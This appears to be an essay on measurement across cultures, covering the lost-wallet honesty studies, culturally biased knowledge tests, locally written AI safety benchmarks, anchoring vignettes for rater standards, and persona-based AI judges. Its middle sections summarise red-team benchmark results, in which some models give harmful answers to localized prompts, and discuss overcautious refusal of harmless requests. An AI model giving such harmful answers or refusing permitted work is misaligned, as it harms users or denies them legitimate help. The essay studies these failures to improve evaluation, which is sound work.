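But Cohn and colleagues also offered the country averages as an objective measure of how civic honesty varies between societies. Scientific American reported that the averages ran from 14% in China to 76% in Switzerland. Email habits matter a lot to these scores, because an employee who puts the wallet in a drawer and waits for the owner without emailing gets the same score as one who steals it.

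The team had already met this problem in Japan. *China Derangement Syndrome*, by the blogger hereticalinsights, quotes David Tannenbaum, one of Cohn's co-authors, on why the study left Japan out. In pilot tests, people took the wallets to nearby police booths instead of contacting the owner, and the researchers couldn't match wallets to drop-off points. Tannenbaum's reason was practical, but the study's measure would also have missed this local form of honesty.

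### The replication in China

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 496 wallets in ten Chinese cities. They sent observers to watch what happened and, unlike the original team, went back for the wallets. Yan (2023), in *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty*, a China Daily article, gives the overall results: recipients emailed 27.4% of the owners, and the researchers recovered 77.8% of the wallets. Hereticalinsights breaks the figures down by whether the wallet held money:

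| Outcome | Wallets without money | Wallets with money |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient emailed the owner | 22.2% | 32.7% |
| Researchers recovered the wallet | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| Researchers recovered the wallet with nothing missing | 75.0% | 65.7% |

Yang and colleagues describe their email rate of 27.4% as similar to the original 14%, although it is nearly twice as high. It is still far below the 40-country average.

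Their explanation was that an honest person in an individualist society contacts the owner, while one in a collectivist society is more likely to keep the wallet safe. As evidence, they reported that countries with higher collectivism scores had lower email rates in the original data, and that recovery rates within China were higher in more collectivist provinces.

### The regression error

Tannenbaum and two other members of the original team replied in a letter. In its supplement, *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”*, they showed that the result within China came from a mistake. Yang and colleagues had measured collectivism by the share of a province's farmland planted with rice, a common proxy in this research. Their regression had roughly this form:

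recovery = β × (rice share of the city's province) + (a separate constant for each city) + other factors

Every city lies in one province and so has one rice share, which means the city constants already absorb whatever the rice share could explain. Raising β and lowering each city's constant to match gives exactly the same predictions, so the data can't determine β. Yang and colleagues had reported a β of 0.456. When the original team changed which city served as the baseline, which should make no difference, β ranged from −1.989 to 0.718. Without the city constants, it fell to 0.097 and was no longer statistically significant. The original team tried 4,400 variants of the analysis, and none gave a significant result.

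Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) responded for the Chinese team in *Reply to Tannenbaum et al*. According to hereticalinsights, they said that measuring collectivism by province rather than by city lessens the problem. But a provincial figure is still constant within each city, so the problem is no smaller. Their other point, that the sample was too small for a null result to mean much, is stronger. The standard error of the corrected coefficient is 0.062, which gives a range of about −0.02 to 0.22. A modest link between collectivism and safekeeping remains possible, but this experiment doesn't establish one.

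### Was safekeeping honest?

The original team also argued that emailing is the better sign of honesty, even in China. The researchers got the wallet back with nothing missing in 88% of cases when the recipient had emailed, compared with 64% when the recipient had not. Of the recovered wallets that had held money, 5% were missing some of it when the recipient had emailed and 13% when the recipient had not, though that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07).

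The same percentages also support Yang and colleagues. Emailing is good evidence that a Chinese employee is honest, but not emailing is poor evidence of dishonesty. Of 496 recipients, about 136 emailed, and about 120 of their wallets came back complete. About 360 didn't email, and about 230 of their wallets came back complete. So roughly two thirds of the complete wallets came from people whom the original measure would have counted as failures.

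Both sides also cited a national survey that Yang and colleagues had run in China. The original team noted that 62% of respondents considered it dishonest not to contact the owner of a lost wallet. Yang and colleagues emphasised that 85% saw safekeeping as part of civic honesty. The original team then recoded the answers and found that more than twice as many people endorsed emailing as safekeeping. According to hereticalinsights, Yang and colleagues objected that the recoding put everyone who endorsed both duties under "emailing".

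The two readings are compatible. If nearly everyone who expected the finder to contact the owner also expected them to keep the wallet safe, then about 62% endorsed both duties and about 23% endorsed only safekeeping. Safekeeping was therefore the more widely accepted duty, but most respondents did not think it was enough.

Researchers also disputed the bottom row of the table, where wallets with money did worse. An employee can't take money from a wallet that never held any, so a wallet with money has one more way to fail. The original team simulated 10,000 experiments in which money had no effect on behaviour, and this scoring rule produced a false positive in 41% of them, instead of the usual 5%. Zhang and colleagues replied that a quarter of the simulated cases were impossible, such as missing money in a wallet without any. But the simulation resets those cases to "nothing missing" before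 scoring them, so the criticism stands. An evaluator who gives one country's prompts more ways to fail than another's will create the same kind of gap.

Tannenbaum and his colleagues partly conceded the main point. NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底?*, a Chinese news report, quotes their letter as agreeing that using a single outcome measure in cross-cultural research "may limit generalizability".

### Changing the channel

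*Randomized studies in China* (Hung, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) suggests a simpler explanation for the low email rate: ordinary Chinese people seldom use email. Chinese respondents rated how likely they would be to put different contact details on their belongings, giving WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app, 5.1 out of 7 and email 3.6. The researchers then handed in 660 wallets in Beijing and Shanghai. Each held a key but no money, and carried a QR code that opened a WeChat page with a button for calling the owner. Recipients pressed the button for 59.3% of the wallets. In the original study, Chinese recipients had reported only 7% of the wallets without money.

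WeChat may not explain the whole difference. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates because they used two cities instead of eight, replaced banks and post offices with pharmacies, and had no group of wallets with an email address. Scanning a code also takes less effort than writing an email, which might raise reporting in Switzerland too. They also found that Chinese respondents were more inclined to suspect a scam when a wallet contained no money, which may help explain the original result. A message assuring recipients that the wallet was safe to report lowered the call rate from 63.4% to 47.3%, perhaps by making them think of a scam. Ignoring a wallet for fear of fraud shows caution rather than dishonesty.

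This evidence is strong enough to reject 14% as an estimate of Chinese honesty, but not to show where China would rank on a fair measure. Yang and colleagues recovered 78% of their wallets, but a ranking would need recovery rates from other countries too. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists only China's. If Swiss employees who didn't email also kept the wallets safe, counting recovered wallets would raise Switzerland's rate as well.

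### The evidence a local item needs

Yang and colleagues had good reason to look for a local form of honesty. But a behaviour isn't a form of honesty just because people in a country often do it instead of what the standard item counts. A local item needs its own evidence that it measures honesty, just as the original item did.

Part of that evidence is what local people think of the act. The evaluator should ask people who aren't being tested, before anyone has seen the scores. In the wallet experiment, only 39% of the recipients said it was dishonest not to contact the owner, against 62% in the national survey. The recipients answered after learning they had been in a study, most of them hadn't emailed the owner, and at least a quarter declined to answer. To find out whether people think keeping the wallet safe is enough to count as honest, the evaluator should describe an employee who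 keeps it for a month and contacts nobody, and ask whether that employee has behaved honestly.

The act should also agree with other signs of the construct. Safekeeping meets this standard reasonably well, though less well than emailing, since 64% of the people who didn't email still had the complete wallet. When two acts are substitutes, the evaluator should compare each with another sign, such as whether the money is still there, rather than with each other.

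Finally, an item must not give high scores for the opposite trait. A wallet that an employee carefully put aside looks the same as one forgotten in a drawer, so indifference can also raise the recovery rate. Some employees may also have planned to keep the wallet and handed it over only when someone asked for it. Better items would distinguish these cases, for instance by recording whether the employee logged the wallet or told a colleague about it.

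The same checks apply to an AI assistant. Suppose that in country B "I'll see what I can do" is a common polite way of saying no, and an evaluator wants to count it as a refusal of a harmful request. Local informants can say whether a listener would take it as a no. The evaluator can then check whether the assistant provides the harmful material when the user persists. The evaluator should also try harmless requests, because if the assistant gives the same reply to those, the phrase may only mean that it hasn't understood the question.

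### How much of a knowledge test is about one country

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) examined how much MMLU, a test of knowledge in subjects such as law and chemistry, depends on knowledge of particular places. MMLU was written in English, but developers often report scores on machine-translated versions. Singh and colleagues sampled 2,850 questions, 50 from each of the test's 57 subjects. At least three annotators read each question and marked whether answering it correctly required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. A question received a label if at least half of its annotators chose that label.

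By this count, 28% of the questions needed such knowledge, ranging from about 3% in science and mathematics to 68% in the humanities. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were Western, and about three quarters of the questions on Western culture required knowledge of the United States. Of the questions with regional labels, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

Every sampled question in the Moral Scenarios subject received a label, because the instructions are to judge by the moral standards of the United States. Translated into Yoruba, these questions can still measure knowledge of American norms, but they would be a poor measure of moral judgement among Yoruba speakers.

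Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on each kind of question and compared the results with rankings on the full sample. An average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the questions that needed no local knowledge, compared with 5.7 on the culture-specific questions. Cultural knowledge is a plausible cause, but the two sets differ in other ways. The culture-specific set has about 800 questions and the other has more than 2,000, so chance affects the culture-specific rankings more. Humanities questions make up 56% of the culture-specific set and only 10% of the other, so a model that is good at history would rank higher on the culture-specific set even if culture played no part. The advice to report the two scores separately is sound either way. The models are now old, but the audit of the questions doesn't depend on them.

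### Safety tests with local authors

Several recent safety tests start from local harms instead of English prompts. XL-SafetyBench defines 25 subcategories of harm for each country, based on its institutions, online platforms and laws. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) uses prompts written in Bengali at different levels of formality, with harm categories based on Bengali norms and local statutes. *KSAFE-MM* (2026) has 14,135 items based on Korean social issues, for models that handle images as well as text. It reports that these items, along with deliberately evasive wording, expose weaknesses that translated tests often miss.

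Test items described as "local" can be made in different ways. The method behind KSAFE-MM relies on AI models trained mostly on English and Chinese material, and native Korean speakers check the results. In TukaBench, data collectors in Nigeria wrote 343 new prompts in English. Translators then put them into seven languages, including Amharic and isiXhosa, and adapted the names, places and institutions.

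TukaBench comes closest to measuring how local content affects scores because, besides newly written prompts, it includes a plain translation and an adapted version of the same 100 English prompts. Akinode and colleagues report that models refused less often in African languages than in English, and least often when the prompts had been adapted to African settings. The comparison between translated and adapted prompts is fairly informative, apart from changes like the one in the Ugandan exam question. Results on the newly written prompts are harder to interpret. The writers tried these prompts on GPT-5.2 and discarded those it easily refused, so the remaining prompts were more difficult as well as more local, and either property could explain worse results.

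A fall in refusals doesn't necessarily mean more harm, either. Akinode and colleagues had a judge model sort each answer into one of three groups: it carried out the harmful request, refused, or did neither, usually because the model seemed to have misunderstood. Results for four of the models were:

| Model | Harmful, English / African languages | Refused, English / African languages | Neither, English / African languages |
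|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% / 38.1% | 56.3% / 17.8% | 3.8% / 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% / 23.5% | 79.0% / 60.7% | 4.5% / 15.8% |
| Grok-4 | 23.1% / 9.0% | 72.1% / 78.7% | 4.8% / 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% / 2.4% | 76.0% / 53.6% | 21.9% / 44.0% |

GPT-3.5 refused far less often in African languages than in English, but its share of harmful answers hardly changed, because most of the lost refusals became answers that missed the point. Counting only refusals would therefore make the model look much more dangerous in these languages, and counting only harmful answers would treat its failure to understand as safe behaviour. Grok-4 gave fewer harmful answers in African languages than in English, so the direction of the change isn't consistent across models. Some answers that miss the point may also be tactful evasions, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such answers to 22% of English prompts,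 which it presumably understood.

TukaBench helps guard against this kind of error by including harmless counterparts, such as a request for ways to get an edge in online exams, alongside the harmful English prompts and their translations. A model that also refuses the harmless prompts is either overcautious or confused, so its refusals of harmful prompts deserve less credit.

The same problem affects Gaikwad's small experiment with machine-translated prompts. He suggests reading its rates of unsafe answers as a lower bound, because other researchers found that safety filters built mainly for English did much worse on fully localized African-language prompts. This reasoning is plausible for the filters, but the bound isn't guaranteed, because a model that understands localized prompts poorly could produce fewer harmful answers.

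All of these locally written tests concern safety. An honesty test would need the same care, and probably more, because local informants would have to judge what each answer would lead a listener to believe.

For the assistant in countries A and B, a shared core with local additions is the most practical choice. Suppose the evaluator uses several hundred prompts of each kind and finds 5% unsafe answers to the shared prompts in both countries, but 6% to A's local prompts and 12% to B's. The developers' safety work may have missed harms particular to B, or B's authors may have written harder prompts. To tell these apart, the evaluator can give both teams the same brief, forbid testing prompts on a model to select them, and ask for a harmless counterpart to each prompt. People in each country who haven't seen the results can then estimate how much harm a full answer would cause. If B's prompts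 are no harder to recognise as harmful than A's and the assistant handles their harmless counterparts well, the 12% is a reason to retrain it. The evaluator should still report the shared and local results separately, since an average would depend on how many local prompts each team wrote.

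## Collecting severity ratings from people with different standards

Once an evaluator has prompts for each country, raters have to judge how much harm the assistant's answers would do. Suppose an answer reveals that a user has HIV. Raters in country A call the harm "moderate" and raters in country B call it "severe". Both groups may expect the user to lose their job, but raters in B use "severe" for smaller losses than raters in A do. Or both groups may reserve "severe" for losing a job, and only raters in B expect that to happen. Either explanation would produce the same average ratings.

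If only the standards differ, the answer does equal harm in both countries and the evaluator should correct the ratings. But if the groups expect different consequences, correcting the ratings could erase a real difference.

Uncorrected answers can be badly misleading. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote the economist Amartya Sen on health in India. People in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state yet report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where medical facilities are poor, report the least. Americans report even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. Taken literally, these reports would mean that Bihar was the healthiest of the three places.

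### How anchoring vignettes work

As a remedy, King and colleagues propose having respondents also score anchoring vignettes on the same scale as everything else. These are short descriptions of invented people whose situations are the same for every respondent.

Their main example concerns political efficacy, or people's power to influence their government. An interviewer asks respondents how much say they have in getting the government to deal with matters they care about. The five possible answers run from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The interviewer then asks the same question about five invented people who all lack clean drinking water. At the top of the scale, Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and looks likely to win. Jane, in the middle, thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain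 to win. Moses, at the bottom, can't vote, feels nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

Every respondent hears about the same Moses. If one gives him "no say at all" and another gives him "little say", they are using the answers differently. The researcher can therefore replace each respondent's answer about themselves with its position among that respondent's own vignette scores. With three vignettes, the recoding rule is:

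| Respondent's own answer | Recoded value |
|---|---|
| Below Moses | 1 |
| Equal to Moses | 2 |
| Between Moses and Jane | 3 |
| Equal to Jane | 4 |
| Between Jane and Alison | 5 |
| Equal to Alison | 6 |
| Above Alison | 7 |

One respondent might report "some say" and rate Moses "little" and Jane "a lot", which gives a recoded value of 3. Another might report only "little say", rate Moses "no say at all" and give Jane the same rating as themselves, which gives a value of 4. The second respondent therefore has more influence, despite a lower self-rating. With J vignettes, there are 2J + 1 possible values. If a respondent ties two vignettes or puts them in the wrong order, the rule may yield only a range of values.

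The method assumes response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that respondents use the answers the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes, which someone with an inferiority complex might not do. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands each vignette as describing the same amount of the construct, apart from random error. King and colleagues found how easily this second assumption can fail when they considered describing a healthy person as able to run 20 km. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa who tried out the questions thought that anyone who would even consider running so far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

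### Tests against known differences

In 2002 King and colleagues asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones the political questions. Mexicans had recently voted out their long-ruling party in a free election, and nothing similar had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans, and the order reversed only after the correction. The Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counted as some influence, and 40% of them placed themselves below Moses.

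The reversal agrees with what outsiders know about the two countries, but the 40% figure is odd, because it is hard to see how so many people could have less say than Moses, who can't vote and thinks nobody in government cares about his problem. To rank below him, a respondent had to give him at least "little say". Some may have read more influence into his story than King and colleagues intended, which would violate vignette equivalence. Their statistical model placed the five vignettes in the intended order, but it assumes that each vignette has the same level in both countries.

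Their test of eyesight is more convincing because it includes a physical measurement. They asked 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road. A random half scored vignettes about other people's sight, and a random half took an eye-chart test. Chinese respondents did considerably worse on the chart. At 6 metres they saw about as well as a person with normal vision does at 10.8 metres, compared with 8.0 metres for the Slovaks. The uncorrected survey answers showed almost no difference between the countries, while the corrected ones showed worse sight in China. The eye chart and the survey use different scales, so the chart results support the direction of the correction but not its size.

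*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, argues that correction usually helps even when response consistency is only roughly true. The error that remains after correction is the difference between the standard a person applies to themselves and the one they apply to the vignettes. This is normally smaller than the error without correction, which is the whole effect of the person's standard. The argument is sound, but it assumes vignette equivalence.

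Standards also vary within countries. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) used vignettes in three national surveys in Qatar, whose citizens are unusually similar in background. Even there, people of different ages, sexes, education levels and social classes used the response scales differently. An evaluator who corrects every rater in a country the same way would miss this variation.

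### Three hundred thousand students

The largest check comes from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds' schooling and skills. He, Buchholz and Klieme (2017), in *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports*, analysed answers from 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions. The students rated how much their mathematics teachers supported them and how well those teachers controlled the class. They also rated three invented teachers for each of these two qualities.

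Correction generally made the scales more comparable in statistical tests of invariance. It also changed the rankings a great deal. Albania, Kazakhstan and Jordan led the uncorrected ranking for teacher support, but Shanghai and Hong Kong came first and second after correction. He and colleagues see this as evidence that vignettes correct for modesty among Asian students.

However, many students put the vignettes in the wrong order. For teacher support, the share ranged from 11% in Russia to 63% in Albania. This was partly because of how the vignettes were written. In the one describing the most support, the teacher sets homework every other day and always returns the answers before examinations. In the middle one, the teacher sets homework once a week and also returns the answers. A student may not regard extra homework as support, and the questions about the student's own teacher didn't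 mention homework.

The correction also needs a rule for students who rate vignettes equally or put them in the wrong order, and the choice of rule can affect the results. On a scale where high values meant less support, He and colleagues gave these students the highest value compatible with their answers. This rule may partly explain Albania's fall from first place, since 63% of its students had misordered the vignettes.

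The same problem affects another encouraging result, the association between teacher support and mathematics scores. It was slightly negative before correction (−0.02) and positive afterwards (0.10), as educational theory predicts. Students who misordered the vignettes tended to be weaker at mathematics, so giving them low values for teacher support could by itself produce some of the positive association. The PISA results are good evidence that standards differ between countries, but weaker evidence that the corrected ranking is right.

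### Correcting a severity rating

In AI evaluation, raters score an assistant's answers instead of themselves, so modesty and pride matter little and response consistency is easier to achieve. Consistency could still fail if raters judge machines more harshly than people, so the vignettes should describe an AI system's actions too.

The evaluator needs at least two vignettes, a mild case and a grave one. King and colleagues give a simple formula for this situation, which assumes that people use the scale evenly and without random error. Let μ (mu) be the severity of the assistant's answer, with the mild case fixed at 0 and the grave case at 1. A rater's score for anything is then a + b × severity, where a is the rater's starting point and b is how far they stretch the scale. So:

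- score for the mild case: z1 = a
- score for the grave case: z2 = a + b
- score for the assistant's answer: y = a + bμ

Solving for μ gives:

μ = (y − z1) / (z2 − z1)

In an invented example, two groups of raters use a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild case (z1) | 2 | 5 |
| Grave case (z2) | 8 | 9 |
| Assistant's answer (y) | 5 | 6 |
| Corrected severity (μ) | (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.50 | (6 − 5) / (9 − 5) = 0.25 |

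Group B gave the answer a higher score than group A did, but it also gave higher scores to both vignettes. Correcting for this reverses the order of the groups, because group A placed the answer halfway between the mild vignette and the grave one, while group B placed it only a quarter of the way from mild to grave.

The recoding rule would have missed this difference, because both groups' answers fall between the two vignettes and would receive a value of 3. The formula gives a finer result because it assumes that a step from 5 to 6 means as much to a rater as a step from 8 to 9. An evaluator who doubts that assumption can add more vignettes between the mild and grave ones and use the recoding rule instead.

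### When groups disagree about the vignettes

Now suppose that in the mild case the assistant reveals a user's religion to a colleague. In A this causes an awkward conversation, but in B the user can lose their job. Suppose also that the two groups use the scale identically, so group B's rating of 5 for the "mild" case accurately reflects greater harm.

Group B's scores then belong on group A's scale, where severity is (score − 2) / 6. The assistant's answer has a severity of 0.50 in A and (6 − 2) / 6 = 0.67 in B. The uncorrected scores ranked the groups correctly, and the correction reversed the ranking by treating a real harm in B as a habit of scoring high. Both conclusions come from the same six numbers, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which is right.

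A third vignette can reveal some errors in the correction. Suppose group A scores an intermediate case at 5, which is halfway (0.50) between its scores for the other two. If the groups differ only in how they use the scale, group B should give that case 5 + 4 × 0.50 = 7. A score of 5.5 would mean that the groups see one of the vignettes differently or that one group uses the scale unevenly. But a score of 7 wouldn't prove that the correction is sound, because group B might consider all three cases worse than group A does while keeping their relative spacing the same, and the check would not detect this.

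Writing the consequences into the vignettes is safer. "The assistant reveals a user's religion" leaves raters to imagine what happens next, whereas "Because of the assistant's mistake, a user loses a week's pay" is much closer to a fixed amount of harm. This fits the earlier definition of severity as an expected loss. The evaluator can then ask raters separately what they think would follow from the assistant's actual answer. A week's pay matters more to someone without savings, so the vignette should also describe the user's circumstances.

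### Signs of real disagreement in AI ratings

Differences in standards can raise, lower or stretch a group's scores, but they can't change the order in which the group ranks items. If two groups rank the same items differently, they disagree about something other than where "severe" begins.

Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, provide the clearest examples. They recruited 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate online comments for ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people. The English set had 100 comments and a scale from 0 to 10. For the ableist comments, the average rating was 6.97 in India and 6.47 in the United States, a gap that could easily come from different standards. But for some comments the differences were much larger and went in opposite directions:

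| Comment | Average rating in India | Average rating in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.56 | 9.11 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.13 | 0.67 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.63 | 5.28 |

American raters considered the compliment more ableist than the question about the partner, while Indian raters considered it much less ableist than the question. Shifting or stretching the rating scale could not reverse the order.

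The raters' explanations suggest that they disagreed both about the harm and about whether "ableist" was the right word for it. Indian raters tended to judge the speaker's intentions and took the compliment as encouragement, while Americans heard condescension. On the question about the partner, an Indian rater described the fear that a partner stays out of pity. Americans found the question rude but said that it could apply to anyone, disabled or not. American raters gave it a toxicity rating of 4.89, and Indian raters gave it 8.00. Evaluators who want to measure severity should ask about the harm without making raters classify it.

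Each comment received only three to five ratings, so individual averages are unreliable. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of four ratings has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. The 7.5-point gap on the partner question is far too large to be chance. The 3.7-point gap on the compliment is less certain, because one or two gaps of that size could arise by chance among 100 comments. However, a similar comment calling a person with ADHD a "superhero" produced a similar gap.

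*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The 637 raters came from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and 20 to 30 of these groups rated each image. Raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

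A woman was more likely than a man to give the higher score, with a probability of 0.55 on the first question and 0.52 on the second, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The comparison between Black and White raters gave probabilities of 0.57 on the first question and 0.53 on the second. If women simply used high scores more readily than men, the gap should have been about the same on both questions, because the same people answered them on the same scale. The smaller gap on the second question suggests that part of the gap on the first reflects personal reactions. The gap may also have narrowed because men and women were guessing at the same general public opinion. "Others" could mean a rater's neighbours or the whole world, so an evaluator who asks such a question should say who the others are.

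Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which earlier raters, trained to apply a safety policy, had been most divided. The dataset is therefore good for studying why people disagree, but it would exaggerate how often they disagree about the images they typically see.

Raters could also explain their scores in comments, and *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 5,372 comments they left. In an image generated from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", some raters saw a man covered in blood, while others noted that the prompt mentioned only paint. Anchoring vignettes would not have resolved this disagreement about what the picture showed. A third of the raters left no comments, so the comments are better for discovering kinds of disagreement than for measuring how common each kind is.

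### What raters' backgrounds explain

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, found that a rater's background explains little of their standard, so adjusting ratings by demographic group would do little to correct for different standards. They had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline, on a scale from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with trafficking children across borders. There were no examples in between, so raters had to decide for themselves what those numbers meant.

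Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27% of the variance in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variance lies between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Even so, a rater's age, education or politics predicts their scores poorly, which is another reason to correct each rater's scores individually.

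Li and colleagues also found that some rater traits mattered more for particular prompts. Political affiliation, for example, slightly changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children. This is only weak evidence of substantive disagreement, because a rater who uses a wider range of the scale will also differ from others more on some prompts than on others.

Knowing how a person has scored other prompts is more useful for predicting their scores than knowing their background. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one rater's scores for 100 prompts, its predictions of that person's scores for the other 50 were off by an average of 19.6 points. When they showed it the average scores of all raters instead, the error was 25.4 points. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to differences in how people weigh harms, but it may also come from some people giving high numbers to nearly everything.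 Asking raters to score a few vignettes in the middle of the scale would have helped separate these explanations.

### What simulated judges can stand in for

Recruiting raters in many countries is expensive, so some evaluators use persona-prompted judges, which are AI models instructed to judge as a person from a given place would. Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of these judges in *CuRSE-Bench*. They wrote 10,709 prompts for AI-generated images that look ordinary to most people but carry a harmful meaning in one of six world regions, such as an insulting gesture or a coded political symbol. At least one native speaker from the region confirmed that each prompt was harmful there. Another 2,648 prompts served as controls and described harms that anyone would recognise.

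One AI model then scored every prompt from 0 to 10 in seven roles. In six, it played an anthropologist from one of the regions and received background information about that region's history and customs; in the seventh, it had no persona. On the culture-specific prompts, the judge from the matching region gave an average score of 7.74, compared with 6.92 from the judge without a persona. Their scores on the control prompts were almost identical. Each regional judge also scored its own region's prompts higher than the other five regional judges did, by an average ranging from 0.58 points for South Asia to 1.35 for North America.

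The judges' regional information seems to account for much of this. In Jang and colleagues' test, the East Asian judge's average score on East Asian prompts was 7.67 with information about East Asia, 7.45 with no regional information, and 7.16 with information about Europe. If the instruction to look for hidden meanings had raised the score by itself, the European information should have worked as well as the East Asian information.

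But a persona can also change how severely a model scores, so control prompts are needed to separate this effect from better cultural understanding. Jang and colleagues repeated the East Asian test with eight other models. In seven of them, the persona raised scores on the control prompts by 0.13 to 0.34 points, and raised scores on the culture-specific prompts more. With GPT-5.4, scores rose by 0.20 points on the control prompts and 0.40 on the culture-specific prompts, so about half of the apparent gain in cultural understanding could have come from a stricter standard.

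The results also don't show that the judges' scores match those of people in each region. The native speakers confirmed that the prompts were harmful, but they did not confirm that the prompts deserved a 7.7. The judges were also simulated anthropologists reading English, who may not react as ordinary residents would.

Other comparisons with human ratings are discouraging, though they used models that are now old. Rastogi and colleagues told a small model the gender, age and ethnicity of the raters it should imitate. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.23 with the human ratings, up from 0.02 without this information. Phutane and Vashistha asked eight models to consider the Indian context when rating ableist comments. Seven models' scores did not change significantly. The average score from the eighth, Nanda, fell from 7.04 to 6.71, even though disabled people in India had given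 higher average ratings than those in the United States.

An evaluator can reasonably use a simulated judge to help find items that may have a local meaning, then send those items to people who live in the country concerned. The simulated judge can't yet establish where people in a country draw the line for "severe". One score per item from one persona also doesn't show how much people in that country disagree with one another. For estimating human scores, the PluriHarms results suggest that showing a model real ratings works better than giving it a demographic description. The evaluator should then check the model's predictions against human ratings the model has not seen.

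### When to correct and when to keep disagreement

Whether to remove differences in raters' standards depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator testing whether an assistant does more harm in country B than in country A should remove them, because the raters are serving as measuring instruments. If the evaluator wants to learn what people in B would consider unacceptable, the raters' standards are part of the answer and should be kept. For instance, a developer deciding when to show users a warning about severe content needs to know what users mean by "severe".

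Even when the aim is to measure harm, the evaluator shouldn't correct away a disagreement about consequences. Correcting the ratings is appropriate if both groups put the vignettes in the same order, intermediate vignettes fall where the formula predicts, and raters give similar accounts of what happens in each case. If the groups rank the vignettes differently or describe different consequences, the evaluator should keep the disagreement as a result and find out what causes it. Sometimes one group is mistaken about local conditions. Users in A and B may also face different risks, in which case both groups can be right.

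The two aims call for different samples:

| | Measuring harm on one scale | Finding out what a population thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Who should rate | People who know local conditions well | A representative sample of the population |
| What each person scores | All the vignettes and a share of the answers | The same limited set of answers, with vignettes as a check |
| Ratings per answer | A few, if many people take part | Many from each group |
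| Main result | Corrected severity | The spread of ratings in each group |

Correction adds random error because the vignette scores are also uncertain. The figures here for the invented example assume that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and that errors in the three scores are independent. With 25 raters per group, the corrected difference of 0.25 has a margin of error of about 0.30, so it could be due to chance. With 100 raters per group, the margin is about 0.15 and the difference is clear. Group B's result is less precise than group A's because its vignette scores are 4 points apart instead of 6. Vignettes that are too similar reduce precision further, but extremely mild or grave ones reveal little about how raters treat the cases in between. *Anchoring Vignettes* recommends spacing them across the range of answers that people give. Its studies of very diverse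 populations usually used five to seven vignettes, and a study of a single country may need fewer.

For the 2,000 answers from each country in the original example, 100 local raters could each score 40 answers and five vignettes. Each answer would then have two ratings, and the vignettes would add only 500 ratings to the 4,000 for answers. The evaluator should shuffle the vignettes and hide their intended order. Repeating the vignettes in later rounds would also help detect changes in raters' standards over the years.

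Studying disagreement about particular answers takes many more ratings per answer. With a standard deviation of 2 points, 25 raters per group give a margin of error of about 1.1 points for the difference on a single answer, and 100 raters give about 0.6. Collecting 100 ratings for each of the 2,000 answers would take 200,000 ratings in each country. A random selection of 100 answers would need only 10,000, and would still show how often the two populations disagree. DIVE has 20 to 30 ratings per image, which is enough to compare large groups across many images. But each image has only about one rater from each of DIVE's 30 narrow groups, which is too few to tell what young Black women, for example, think of any single image.

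## Testing whether an item works the same way in every group

A prompt may work differently in two languages even after an evaluator has chosen prompts carefully and corrected the raters' scores. To detect this, the evaluator has to compare models at the same level of the construct and see whether the language still makes a difference. If it does, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF). Comparing success rates isn't enough, because AI models may perform worse overall in the second language.

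The usual tests estimate the level of the construct from the answers to other items. Psychologists use factor models when scores are graded, such as ratings from 0 to 10, and item response models when each answer is marked pass or fail. Both need many test-takers. In AI evaluation, the test-takers are usually different AI models, and the groups are the language versions of the test.

### The invariance ladder

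A factor model treats the score on an item as a straight-line function of the construct:

x = τ + λθ + ε

Here x is the score and θ is the amount of the construct. The loading, λ (lambda), is how much the score rises for each unit of θ. The intercept, τ (tau), is the expected score when θ is zero, and ε (epsilon) is random error. The earlier formula for severity ratings, a + b × severity, has the same form but without the error term.

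Each item has its own equation in each group. Psychologists check how much of these equations the groups share, starting with the weakest requirement:

| Step | What the groups share | What an evaluator may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | The same items depend on the same constructs | The structure of the construct, but no scores |
| Metric invariance | Also the loadings | Differences between test-takers within each group, and how the construct relates to other things |
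| Scalar invariance | Also the intercepts | The groups' averages |

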